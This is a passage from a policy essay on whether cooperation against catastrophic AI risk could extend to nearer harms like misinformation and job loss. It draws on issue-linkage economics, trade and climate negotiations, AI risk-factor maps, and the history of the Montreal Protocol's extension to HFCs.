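Pooling works in this example because accident reporting is easy to enforce. If both agreements offered a yearly gain of 5 and a one-off gain of 2, pooling would double both gains and make neither agreement easier to enforce. More generally, linking identical, independent issues does not help identical governments enforce agreements. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston proved this result in 1990 for companies that collude in several markets, and Conconi applies it to governments.

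The hopeful argument therefore works only if an agreement on catastrophic risk has more deterrence than it needs for its own enforcement. A pause in the AI race seems unlikely to meet that condition. Its benefits could be enormous, but so could the gain from secretly continuing, and a government that got far enough ahead might no longer fear punishment. The agreement would need all the deterrence it could get, leaving none to help enforce rules on deepfakes.

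Some safety measures demand so little that a government would take them whatever its rival did, so nobody would believe a threat to stop them. For example, a state that would warn others about an escaped AI system purely in its own interest can't use the warning as leverage in negotiations over labels. Linking issues is useful when a state gains a lot from mutual cooperation but would stop cooperating if the other side stopped.

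Fear of extinction raises the value of cooperation, which makes the prospect of losing it a stronger deterrent. But it also makes threats to withdraw less believable, because withdrawing would look reckless. If Washington believed that exchanging accident reports with Beijing helped to prevent human extinction, it would hardly stop because Chinese companies had failed to label some videos, and Beijing would know this. A threat to suspend something less vital, such as a joint research programme, would be more believable.

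### When the issues affect each other

The calculation assumes that payoffs add up, so the loss from both agreements collapsing equals the sum of the losses from each collapsing alone. Giancarlo Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* examines this case and two where payoffs don't add up. If the issues are separate, linking them can shift unused enforcement power from one to the other, as in the example. If they are substitutes, linking them creates additional enforcement power, and if they are complements, it reduces enforcement power.

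Two issues are substitutes if an agreement on one makes up for the lack of an agreement on the other. For example, accident reports and labels might both reassure the public, so that a government could cope without one but not without both. It would then lose more than the 7 a year in the example if both ended. If it lost 9, the pooled agreement would just hold at a d of 0.4, because two-thirds of 9 is 6.

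Complements are worth more together than apart. Suppose labels were useless without accident reports. A government that lost the reports would also lose the benefit of the labels, so losing both would reduce its payoff by only 5. If cheating on both also brought in 8 instead of 6, the pooled agreement would fail even at a d of 0.6, because the discounted future losses would total 7.5, less than the 8 gained by cheating. For issues like these, Spagnolo suggests governments could do better by giving each one to a separate, independent national agency.

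The more closely two AI rules are connected, the more sense it may make to link them by negotiating them together and having one office run them. But if each rule depends on the other, threatening to withdraw both adds less deterrence than it seems to.

Limão (2002) examines whether linking issues creates enforcement power or only moves it between agreements. In his model, two countries set tariffs and environmental taxes. If the policies are independent, like tariffs on cars and rules on whaling, linkage only moves enforcement power, so governments get stricter environmental rules by accepting higher tariffs, or lower tariffs by accepting weaker environmental rules. This result is less encouraging than the labelling example because Limão assumes governments have already pushed each agreement as far as its own threats allow, leaving no spare enforcement power.

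Linkage can strengthen both agreements if cheating on one makes cheating on the other less rewarding. For example, tariffs and emissions standards for cars both affect car prices. A government would cheat by raising the tariff and weakening the standard. But if the higher tariff makes the standard more valuable, the government gains less from cheating on both than the sum of what it would gain from cheating on each alone. Limão calls such policies strategic complements. His result is compatible with Spagnolo's because it concerns how policies affect each other, while Spagnolo's concerns how governments value the benefits.

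In Limão's model, policies interact like this only if the pollution crosses borders, governments care a lot about it, and industries that compete with imports have little political power. Conconi describes a related model by Josh Ederington in which pollution stays inside each country. In that model, linking enforcement brings no benefit if the punishment is a permanent end to cooperation.

These are models of tariffs and pollution, so they can only suggest what might happen with AI. If their results carry over, linking issues is more likely to help with misinformation, which crosses borders easily, than with a biased hiring program whose victims all live in one country. In that case, powerful AI companies could also make a linked agreement less effective even after governments had signed it.

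### Evidence from alliances

It is hard to test whether linkage works because archives preserve treaties but often lack records of failed negotiations. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, therefore searched diplomatic histories for failed European alliance talks. His full data cover 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, of which 127 ended without agreement. He compared talks in which one side offered trade cooperation with similar talks in which neither did.

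From 1860 to 1945, an offer of trade cooperation raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points, according to Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*. Historians may have missed some offers that didn't lead to agreement, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. When Poast allowed for this, the largest effect consistent with the evidence was 23 points.

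Linking issues may also make states more likely to keep their promises. In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013), Poast studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals and are in constant danger of invasion. Those whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than other buffer states, and their allies broke the alliance terms less often.

These results rest on very few cases, since only 12 of the 308 negotiations included an offer of trade. Diplomats may also have made such offers when they were already close to a deal. In a 2013 article with the same title as the dissertation, Poast found no benefit for the years 1815 to 1859. Offers of trade in that period were associated with a chance of agreement 51 percentage points lower, though the sample was tiny. He suggests that governments valued free trade less before 1860. If so, adding an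 issue helps only when the other side wants what is offered.

Which issue helped the other matters for the spillover argument. In Poast's cases, states negotiating about their survival added trade to make an alliance more attractive. Similarly, a state that cared about misinformation could demand action on it before joining an AI safety agreement. That state would then be offering cooperation on catastrophe in exchange for action on a nearer harm. The exchange would depend on its existing concern about misinformation, which talk of extinction would not have created.

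### Evidence from farm trade

Agricultural markets are among the hardest to open because farmers are well organised and politicians fear them. Davis (2001, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*) studied 267 cases in which the United States asked Japan or the European Union to open its farm markets between 1970 and 1999. She rated each case by how firmly the negotiation tied farming to industry or services. With other factors held at their average, moving from no link to the strongest link raised the probability of major liberalisation by 70 percentage points for Japan and 41 for the EU. A strong American threat of retaliation raised it by 38 points for Japan and had no clear effect on the EU.

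The strongest links between issues came mainly from the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks of 1986 to 1994, in which members had to accept most of the results as a single package. Japanese exporters stood to gain from the industrial parts, so they pressed their government to be more flexible on farming. In 1993 Japan agreed to end its ban on rice imports. In talks among Pacific countries five years later, members could choose which parts to accept. Japanese business stayed mostly silent, and the government refused even a small concession on fish.

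Davis counted each product as a separate case, and nearly fifty of her cases came from the Uruguay Round, so something else about that round could account for part of the effect she attributed to linkage. Linkage also wasn't the only way to overcome the farm lobby. A ruling that Japan had broken trade rules raised the probability of major liberalisation by 66 percentage points, almost as much as a strong link did.

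Her explanation of linkage is still useful here. Linkage brings in a powerful group that wouldn't otherwise care about the harder issue. For AI, that could mean safety campaigners, or companies that wanted the stability of a global agreement, lobbying for workers' protections because the treaty couldn't pass without those protections. They would have no reason to do so if governments could drop the protections and sign the rest. But the rule that made Japanese exporters lobby for rice imports also made the whole round vulnerable, and a deadlock over farming halted the talks in December 1990.

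### Evidence from climate talks

Climate change is a closer comparison, because negotiators have linked a feared catastrophe with money, technology and help for countries already suffering damage. In a 2011 article, Jepsen examined one of the main working groups in the UN talks. He judged how likely agreement on each issue would have been if the parties had negotiated it separately, then compared this with what they achieved together. He concluded that linkage had contributed to agreements on technology, deforestation, finance and adapting to a warmer climate, but had done less to help negotiators agree on cuts in greenhouse gas emissions.

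This is fairly encouraging for nearer harms, since the surrounding issues made more progress than the central one. Governments that can't agree to slow down AI might still agree to help workers retrain. But money for adaptation was part of a bargain in which rich countries wanted poorer ones to accept climate commitments, and help with retraining would need to be part of a similar bargain over AI. Jepsen's comparison also depends on his judgement of what separate talks would have produced, and he simplified the negotiations to two sides, developed and developing countries.

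Jepsen's 2013 dissertation, *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed*, traces 25 links between issues across the negotiations that produced the 1992 climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Copenhagen Accord. Linking issues allowed negotiators to make package deals, but only when there were potential gains to trade, someone led the process and the parties saw it as legitimate. Even the successful packages took more time and effort than necessary.

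Linking issues may also do little to make countries keep an agreement. Musgrave cites a study by Michael Tomz that found little evidence that creditors get countries to repay their debts by threatening their trade. This offers little support for enforcement linkage, at least when it is informal. Even a link written into an agreement may have little force. Conconi reports a comparison of 14 European and 14 American trade agreements by Henrik Horn and colleagues. The European ones contained almost four times as many provisions on matters beyond the WTO's remit, such as labour and the environment, but many of these were legally unenforceable.

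### Why campaigners may not trust a link

Linking issues also affects alliances between groups inside a country. American trade negotiators have added environmental rules to their agreements since the 1990s, partly to win over environmental groups. Some of these groups supported the agreements, while others with similar aims kept opposing them.

Lee's *Organizing for Issue Linkage* records the positions of 32 environmental groups on ten sets of trade negotiations and rules between 2002 and 2023. Groups with more ties to international environmental organisations were more likely to support a linked agreement. The predicted chance of a group taking a supportive position in a given year was 5.7 per cent with no ties and 50.5 per cent with 55 ties, the maximum. The average group had five ties and a predicted chance of about 7 per cent, so most of the difference comes from a few unusually well-connected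 groups. The study can't rule out that groups which already favoured international rules formed more of these ties.

Lee argues that linking issues helps groups check whether governments keep their promises. The American trade agreement with Peru, for example, included rules against illegal logging. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, obtained export permits that Peru had to issue under the treaty on trade in endangered species, and compared them with reports by Peruvian forest inspectors. In a third of the cases, timber had come from sites where the inspectors had found no legal logging. The group published its findings in 2012, but the American government didn't ask Peru to verify a shipment under the agreement until 2016.

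The Sierra Club, a larger group with fewer international ties, remained sceptical of such agreements. It allied with the steelworkers' union and asked for duties on paper imports linked to illegal logging. Unions and groups that campaign on deepfakes could make the same choice about an AI treaty. A clause on automation would give them little reason to support the treaty if they could not find out when a company broke the rules or make a government act.

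Groups that distrust an agreement can still win concessions by opposing it. *Defensive issue linkage*, a study of the United States, the EU and Malaysia, traces many environmental clauses in trade agreements to opposition from environmental groups. The groups wanted to protect existing policies from trade law, and governments added new environmental commitments to get enough support for ratification. Critics of extinction framing might therefore win more for workers by threatening to oppose a treaty on catastrophic risk than by ignoring it.

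### What a link to catastrophic risk would need

An agreement that linked catastrophic risk to a nearer harm would have to meet several conditions:

1. At least one government whose cooperation the others need must want action on the nearer harm, and the others must be willing to pay for it. Two governments that fear only catastrophe will leave it out.
2. The agreement on catastrophic risk must be easy enough to enforce that it has deterrence to spare. Accident reporting might qualify, but a pause in the race probably wouldn't.
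3. Governments must be able to see breaches. Inspectors can check whether a video carries a label, but would struggle to prove that a company dismissed its clerks because of AI.
4. The penalty must be believable, which rules out abandoning vital safety measures over a minor breach.
5. A dispute over the nearer harm must not be able to block safety measures that governments could agree on separately.

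The last condition is hard to combine with the first, because if governments can sign the safety measures separately, those that don't care about the nearer harm can leave it out. A compromise would be to sign the easiest safety measures at once and link the nearer harm only to later benefits, such as access to chips. Countries that wanted those benefits would have to accept rules on the nearer harm, but a dispute over labels could not stop the sharing of accident reports.

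Even a link that met all these conditions would have to compete with links to trade, which governments already use to protect workers. Under the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, anyone can complain to the American government about labour rights at a factory in Mexico, and the government can investigate. Lee describes how the government handled a complaint about a General Motors plant, with the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, as an observer. Governments could use the same method against abusive management software. A threat to withdraw a tariff cut is also easier to believe than a threat to stop cooperating on AI safety, because carrying it out wouldn't make a catastrophe more likely.

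## Which nearer harms share causes and remedies with catastrophic risk

Governments would not have to trade one issue for another if a single measure protected people from both a catastrophe and a nearer harm. The third premise of the spillover argument depends on such overlap, which is also the basis of substantive linkage. A nearer harm might lead to a catastrophe, share a cause with it or respond to the same remedy, and any of these can be true without the others. For example, a laboratory can test whether a model helps people build weapons and whether it deceives voters, even if deceiving voters never leads to a catastrophe.

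### How small harms might add up

Many accounts of AI catastrophe have one decisive moment, such as a superintelligent machine seizing the world's resources to pursue a trivial goal. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this decisive risk with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken societies until a further shock causes a collapse they can't recover from. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission does little damage alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also lists mass unemployment and the erosion of shared knowledge as accumulative risks.

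In Kasirzadeh's example of a "perfect storm" in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of false information have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

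One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. This explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why it would be permanent, since the world economy recovered from the pandemic.

Misinformation also matters more than job loss in Kasirzadeh's scenario, because it directly hinders the response to the blackout. Job loss mainly adds to the unrest, and a blackout across three continents would be a disaster even with full employment. She presents the scenario as an illustration, gives no probability for it, and wants researchers to test the idea with simulations.

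Even if she is right, an agreement that grew out of extinction framing might not address accumulative risk. She thinks decisive risk calls for central control of advanced AI, like the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she wants many bodies to monitor particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Governments could combine the two, but an inspectorate that watched a few leading laboratories would not notice a country's labour market failing.

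### A causal map from present systems

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) tried to trace the connections between nearer harms and existential risk one by one. In their terms, a "risk factor" is anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to, even if it wouldn't cause one directly. War between great powers is the usual example.

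Their map starts with existing AI and systems already under development. Arrows lead from these, through social media, cybersecurity and relations between states, companies and citizens, to several possible catastrophes:

- Rivalry between states can start an AI arms race, in which developers neglect safety and lose control of a powerful system. It can also lead to a war with nuclear or biological weapons.
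- AI can help someone design a dangerous pathogen.
- Training large models produces carbon emissions.
- Surveillance can help a repressive government stay in power permanently.
- Social media can spread falsehoods that weaken the response to pandemics and climate change. It can also polarise politics, which makes it harder to pass laws against any large danger.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's map has no direct arrow from misinformation to uncontrolled AI. Diplomats discussing runaway systems would have only a general reason to discuss misinformation, which is that polarised countries govern badly, while those discussing pandemics would have a more specific one. Job loss has no path on the map, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say the map is incomplete, so someone could add a path through unrest like the one in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

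Tension between states affects five of the six sources of risk on Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's map, which makes it look especially important. This gives the hopeful argument some support, since cooperation that eased the rivalry between the United States and China might reduce several dangers at once. But the map doesn't show how strong each connection is, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call comparisons based on it "speculative at best".

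### When a causal link is strong enough to guide policy

A long enough chain of causes can connect almost any two problems. The World Economic Forum's *Digital Trust and Safety* (2026) describes false information as seemingly worsening every other risk on the forum's global list. If so, negotiators have no special reason to include it in an AI treaty just because it also worsens AI risk.

Part of the difficulty is that risk factors are defined by correlation. Y is a risk factor for a catastrophe X if P(X|Y) > P(X), meaning that X is more likely when Y is present than overall. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* points out that this is equivalent to P(Y|X) > P(Y), so the test can't show which of the two causes the other, or whether something else causes both.

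For example, suppose that half of all possible futures contain severe misinformation. The chance of catastrophe is 3 per cent in those futures and 1 per cent in the others, so it is 2 per cent overall. Misinformation passes the test, but it would also pass if wars caused both the misinformation and the catastrophes, and then removing the misinformation would not prevent any catastrophes.

Long causal chains also tend to be weak. Suppose misinformation raises the chance of polarisation by 20 percentage points, and polarisation does the same for legislative deadlock, deadlock for weak AI laws, and weak laws for a disaster. If each step depends only on the one before, misinformation raises the chance of disaster by 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 of a percentage point. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that even a tiny reduction in existential risk can be extremely valuable. But many other problems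 have equally long chains leading to disaster, so governments can't use this point to decide which to tackle.

A causal link is strong enough to guide policy if evidence shows that reducing the nearer harm would make a catastrophe less likely, and by enough to compete with measures aimed at the catastrophe itself. The accounts above don't provide that evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which draws similar pathways, describes its arrows as possibilities that need causal investigation. Even the direction of an effect can be uncertain. Mass unemployment might destabilise a country, but it might also turn voters against AI and lead their government to slow its development.

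It is easier to argue that nearer harms and catastrophic risk share a cause. A company rushing to release a model before its rivals has less time to test whether the model helps people make weapons or fake videos of politicians. More capable models can also replace more workers. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* lists a harsher economy and unparalleled manipulation among the possible effects of such systems on poorer countries.

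Slowing the race could therefore reduce all these harms, but governments have written little about how. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 American federal documents on AI, including bills that never passed. Competitive pressure appeared as a risk in 251 of them, but only 41 described measures against it in detail.

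### What each remedy acts on

Shared remedies are a better basis for the third premise, because a remedy can work on two problems that have nothing else in common. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics, which mostly studies present harms, and AI safety, which pays more attention to future dangers. Both fields work on auditing, risk assessment and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that central safety methods, such as making models more robust, apply to present systems as much as future ones.

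The two fields share methods but have done little work together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged from the other field. Only 59 papers seriously tried to connect the two, and none of those dealt with making systems robust against attack. Labour conditions featured far more in the ethics papers.

The table compares seven remedies by what they could plausibly do:

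| Remedy | Catastrophic risk | Misinformation | Labour harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Finds dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons | Finds out how readily a model deceives people or makes fakes | Finds bias, but can't predict how many staff buyers will replace |
| Incident reporting | Warns others about escapes and stolen models | Reveals fakes and campaigns that someone has noticed | Records unfair dismissals, but not jobs that employers never advertise |
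| Independent audits | Check developers' safety claims | Check safeguards against fakes | Find bias in hiring and management software |
| Whistleblower protection | Brings hidden dangers to light | Brings hidden misuse to light | Brings abusive management software to light |
| Labels on synthetic media | Little effect | Help people recognise fakes | No effect |
| Limits based on computing power | Single out or restrict the most powerful models | Miss small models that make fakes | Slow automation only if they slow AI development |
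| Retraining and unemployment insurance | Might reduce unrest | No effect | Help people who lose work |

The first four remedies have the most overlap, though governments would have to design them with nearer harms in mind. A whistleblower law that covered only catastrophic risk would not protect an engineer who revealed that her company had ignored election deepfakes. An auditor who can judge an AI laboratory's biological safeguards may know nothing about discrimination in hiring.

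Testing and reporting can also miss harms that build up slowly. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but together they may make the user less willing to consider another view. A test of single replies would find nothing wrong, and there would be no incident to report.

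Li and colleagues don't claim that this is common, and they want researchers to follow users over time to find out. Gradual job losses pose the same difficulty, and a system for preventing catastrophes might not collect the employment statistics that would reveal them.

Limits based on computing power focus more narrowly on catastrophic risk. Governments can use them to decide which models need testing, or to forbid training above a certain size. South Korea uses about 10²⁶ calculations as a reference point for the models it watches most closely. As methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed limit misses a growing number of dangerous systems.

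A limit on computing power might cover some of the most persuasive models. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, content from models with more computing power was more likely to change people's views in experiments. But a person can fake a politician's voice with a much smaller model.

Labels on AI-generated content could help people recognise a fake announcement of war, but they would not stop an AI system from escaping its developers' control. They also work best when people follow the rules, since someone running a covert campaign would try to remove them.

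### Misinformation on a list of extreme risks

A recent proposal shows which nearer harms an agenda on catastrophic risk might include. *The Essential Convergence*, published in July 2026 by the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, calls for a global compact on extreme AI risks. The four risks it lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and irreversible loss of human control; job loss is not included.

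The think tank based the list on concerns that recur in different countries' policies, so it is a reasonable guide to what governments might discuss, but it is one group's reading of those policies and states have not negotiated it. ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the launch in Geneva, says the four risks are hard to contain within borders, can escalate quickly and may set off failures in several sectors at once. It describes the persuasion risk as coordinated influence campaigns that could undermine democracy, distort public information and weaken social trust.

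Governments can bring misinformation into a catastrophe agenda by redefining it as a security threat. American policy already does this to some extent. Of the documents that Hung and colleagues studied, 130 mentioned disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, compared with 112 for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The first figure overstates the attention to misinformation because the category includes surveillance. Of the 91 documents that mentioned false or misleading information, 44 per cent also addressed national security.

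Limiting the definition to coordinated campaigns would leave out many everyday falsehoods, such as a chatbot giving the wrong date for an election or a person sharing a false cancer cure because he believes it. The fake video showing Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the Irish election might not qualify either, unless investigators could link it to a larger operation.

A treaty against hostile influence campaigns would leave out a source of misinformation that may contribute to catastrophic risk. In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's account, misinformation weakens the response to pandemics partly because recommendation systems promote emotional content to keep people online. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the business model behind it may help spread more falsehoods than foreign agents do.

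Treating misinformation as a security threat could also endanger freedom of speech. Governments might agree that manipulation is dangerous but disagree about who is doing it, so one could use the agreement against a foreign intelligence service and another against its own opposition. If officials monitored private conversations to find manipulation, they would build the kind of surveillance that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen connect to permanent dictatorship. A narrower rule, such as a promise between governments not to run covert AI campaigns in each other's elections, would avoid some of this danger because it would restrict governments rather than their citizens.

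Even after redefinition, the remedies may not cover misinformation. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests that companies report critical incidents, ideally within about 72 hours. Its six examples of such incidents include stolen models, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and failed biological safeguards. None is an influence campaign, though mass persuasion is one of the article's four main risks. Governments could add influence campaigns, but they would have to agree on when persuasion counts as an incident.

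According to the same article, cooperation on civil aviation and nuclear safety started with narrow, practical steps and grew from there. This gives the spillover argument some support, but those arrangements grew mainly within their own fields. Sundeep Waslekar, the report's principal author, wants the compact's thresholds to cover only the four risks. That may make the compact easier to sign, but it would also exclude other harms.

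Under a more flexible part of the Strategic Foresight Group's plan, countries that import AI could require certification or set conditions when public bodies buy it. A country that wanted labels on synthetic media could use the same powers to demand them, without waiting for the United States or China to include them in a treaty. The country would need a large enough market, or enough allies, to make companies comply.

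### Why labour policy is harder to share

Everyone would lose from an engineered pandemic, but automation creates winners as well as losers. When a bank replaces its clerks with software, its owners and perhaps its customers gain at the clerks' expense. The main question is how much the winners should pay to help the losers. Governments usually answer it through national taxes, benefits and employment law, and another country's government has little reason to pay for retraining those clerks.

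Hung and colleagues think disputes of this kind may explain why American federal documents contain so little on the subject. Inequality and declining job quality appeared in only 36 of the 684 documents, and seven of those gave detailed measures. This suggests that lawmakers don't usually address these harms through AI policy. It doesn't show that American workers lack protection, because the count leaves out general labour laws that don't mention AI.

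Rapid automation could change this. Suppose two countries each host AI companies that earn profits of 100, and each wants to fund unemployment insurance with a 20 per cent tax on those profits. If both impose the tax, each raises 20. If only one does and three-quarters of its companies' profits move abroad, it raises 5. Each country may then be reluctant to go first, even if both want to help their workers.

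The pace of deployment presents a similar problem, because a country that made its firms replace workers gradually could lose business to countries that didn't. If automation removed jobs as fast as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, unemployment would also begin to resemble the risks on the Strategic Foresight Group's list. It would hit many countries at once, and falling incomes could spread the damage through banks, public budgets and trade.

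Governments have already attempted joint action on tax without being driven by a fear of extinction. In 2021, 130 countries and jurisdictions joined a plan to divide the right to tax large multinational companies and set a minimum tax rate. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite it as an example of how hard it is for states to deal with global technology firms. If automation made a shared tax on AI profits necessary, that plan would be a more obvious starting point for finance ministries than an agreement on runaway AI.

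## The ozone treaty and its extension to climate

The best evidence that cooperation can spread from one danger to another comes from the ozone treaty. In 1987, after a frightening warning, governments agreed to limit chemicals that destroy ozone. In 2016 they extended the treaty to a group of gases that barely affect ozone but warm the climate. This extension spread cooperation to a new danger, and it came about for rather different reasons than the original agreement.

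### From a warning to a treaty

Most of the Earth's ozone lies more than 10 kilometres up, in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet (UV) light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans because CFCs react with very little. For the same reason, they reach the stratosphere intact, and strong UV light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom pulls one of the three oxygen atoms off an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. When a loose oxygen atom bonds with the one the chlorine took, the chlorine is free to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way.

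Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and they called for a boycott of CFC sprays. Consumers in North America and Scandinavia joined the boycott, and the United States and several other governments then banned or restricted the sprays, as Andersen, Rockström and colleagues recount in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*. Emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals stayed flat for about a decade. Meanwhile, producers promoted CFCs for new uses, such as electronics and aerospace, and emissions rose quickly again from 1985.

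Governments began negotiating an ozone treaty in 1981 and adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. It commits members to cooperate on research, monitoring and data but doesn't require them to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported the ozone hole, a severe seasonal thinning over Antarctica. In September 1987 about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to limit some CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries got ten more years to comply.

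Trade restrictions were one of two features of the treaty that drew in countries that might have stayed out. Members could not buy the controlled chemicals from non-members or, later, sell to them. The restrictions also covered products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each new member therefore shrank the market left to non-members. The threat of restrictions was credible because enforcing them cost members little.

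The other was money from the Multilateral Fund, which members set up in 1990 to pay developing countries the "incremental costs" of complying, such as the extra expense of converting a factory to a different chemical. China and India joined the treaty only after the fund was created.

### What fear contributed

Andersen and colleagues, some of whom helped to run the treaty, describe policymakers who faced "an existential risk" and listened to science. Fear prompted the boycott, and the ozone hole made the 1987 negotiations far more urgent. But the Vienna Convention came before the news of the hole, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists confirmed that CFCs had caused the hole.

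The ozone problem was also unusually manageable. Parker and Young point out in *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* that the treaty covered a specific set of chemicals and a limited number of companies, so few actors could block it, and that safer replacements were available. The American government's analysis suggested that cutting CFCs was worth it for the United States even if no other country did the same. A government in that position has no reason to wait for others, unlike the players in the threshold experiments.

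The history of CFCs before 1987 offers a rough way to separate the effect of fear from that of the other conditions. People heard the same warning about the same chemicals, but only some uses declined. Spray cans, which could easily use a different propellant, lost their CFCs within a few years, while sales of CFCs for electronics grew. Shoppers can also boycott a hairspray much more easily than a solvent they never see, so substitutes weren't the only difference. Still, fear seems to have worked best where CFCs were easy to give up.

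### A climate benefit as a by-product

CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so phasing them out slowed global warming without any negotiation about the climate. According to Andersen and colleagues, the treaty has kept the world 0.1 to 0.2°C cooler than it would otherwise be, a difference that should reach 0.5 to 1.0°C by the middle of the century. Parker and Young put the avoided warming at 2.5°C by 2100. Of this, 1.7°C would have come from the greenhouse effect of the CFCs themselves. The other 0.8°C would have come from extra carbon dioxide in the air, because plants would have grown less under intense UV light and so absorbed less of it.

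The forecasts for mid-century and 2100 compare the real world with one in which use of these chemicals kept growing without controls. Since boycotts and national bans had already held emissions flat for a decade, the world would probably have avoided some of that warming without a treaty.

Phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals also slowed global warming, so governments got a climate benefit without having to cooperate on anything new. They did have to once the hydrofluorocarbons that replaced those chemicals began to add to warming.

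### How HFCs entered the treaty

Manufacturers replaced CFCs first with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost none. But some HFCs warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By 2016, when the treaty's members were asked to address this problem, HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. The growth came mainly from replacing the chemicals the treaty was eliminating, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a review by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

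In 2009, Micronesia, a Pacific island state, proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. For the next four years the large developing countries refused, arguing that the treaty had no jurisdiction over greenhouse gases. In *Growing apart*, Yang (2023) uses interviews with delegates and observation of later meetings to trace what changed these countries' position.

In June 2013, China agreed with the United States to reduce HFCs using "the expertise and institutions of the Montreal Protocol". That September, India agreed only to consider the idea. At a meeting in Bangkok a month later, India's chief delegate, A. Duraisamy, asked members to strike HFCs from the agenda. He said the treaty was for ozone-depleting substances and "clearly, the amendment does not belong under this forum". Kuwait and Saudi Arabia supported India, as Radhakrishnan reported in *Montreal Protocol* (2013), while the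 United States, Canada, Mexico and Micronesia opposed the request.

Delegates disagreed about costs as well as the law. By the end of the week, those from developing countries were talking mostly about costs, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth. Some alternatives to HFCs were flammable, and others were expensive because of patents. China's delegate wanted a firm promise of money from rich countries, and India complained that the Multilateral Fund paid only incremental costs, not the full cost of a transition. Members agreed only to a study and a workshop.

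Yang attributes the difference between China and India mainly to where their companies sold their products. Chinese makers of refrigerants and air conditioners depended on exports, and rich countries were turning away from HFCs. In 2011 the European Union banned one common HFC from the air conditioning of new car models. It also stopped accepting carbon credits that Chinese factories had earned under the climate convention by burning HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants. That decision removed one reason to keep these gases under the climate convention. By the end of 2012, Chinese firms had arranged to make newer chemicals with DuPont and Honeywell.

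These companies still didn't want early limits. Industry reports suggested freezing HFCs in the late 2020s, or at least after 2024, but the Chinese government accepted a freeze in 2024. A participant told Yang that "economics sometimes has to submit to politics".

India's manufacturers sold mostly at home, where they expected demand to grow by 10 to 12 per cent a year, and the largest tripled its HFC capacity in 2014. In the end, Indian companies and officials worried less about foreign pressure than about China getting ahead in markets, technology and funding. After Narendra Modi became prime minister in May 2014, American negotiators linked possible investment in India's power sector to an agreement on climate. In September, India accepted that the ozone treaty could regulate HFCs.

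The remaining dispute was about deadlines and money. India's opening proposal in 2015 would have frozen its HFCs in 2031 and had rich countries pay the full cost of conversion. On the last night of talks in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, the American secretary of state, John Kerry, met India's environment minister twice before the United States accepted a separate schedule for India and nine other countries. Sinha, in *Coolants that warm earth on way out, finally*, lists the terms:

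| Group | Baseline years | Freeze | First cut of 10% | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2011–13 | None | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–22 | 2024 | 2029 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Gulf states | 2024–26 | 2028 | 2032 | 85% by 2047 |

India's later freeze date meant its firms could expect to switch more cheaply. Yang notes that patents on one of the main substitutes would expire between 2025 and 2029, around the time of the freeze.

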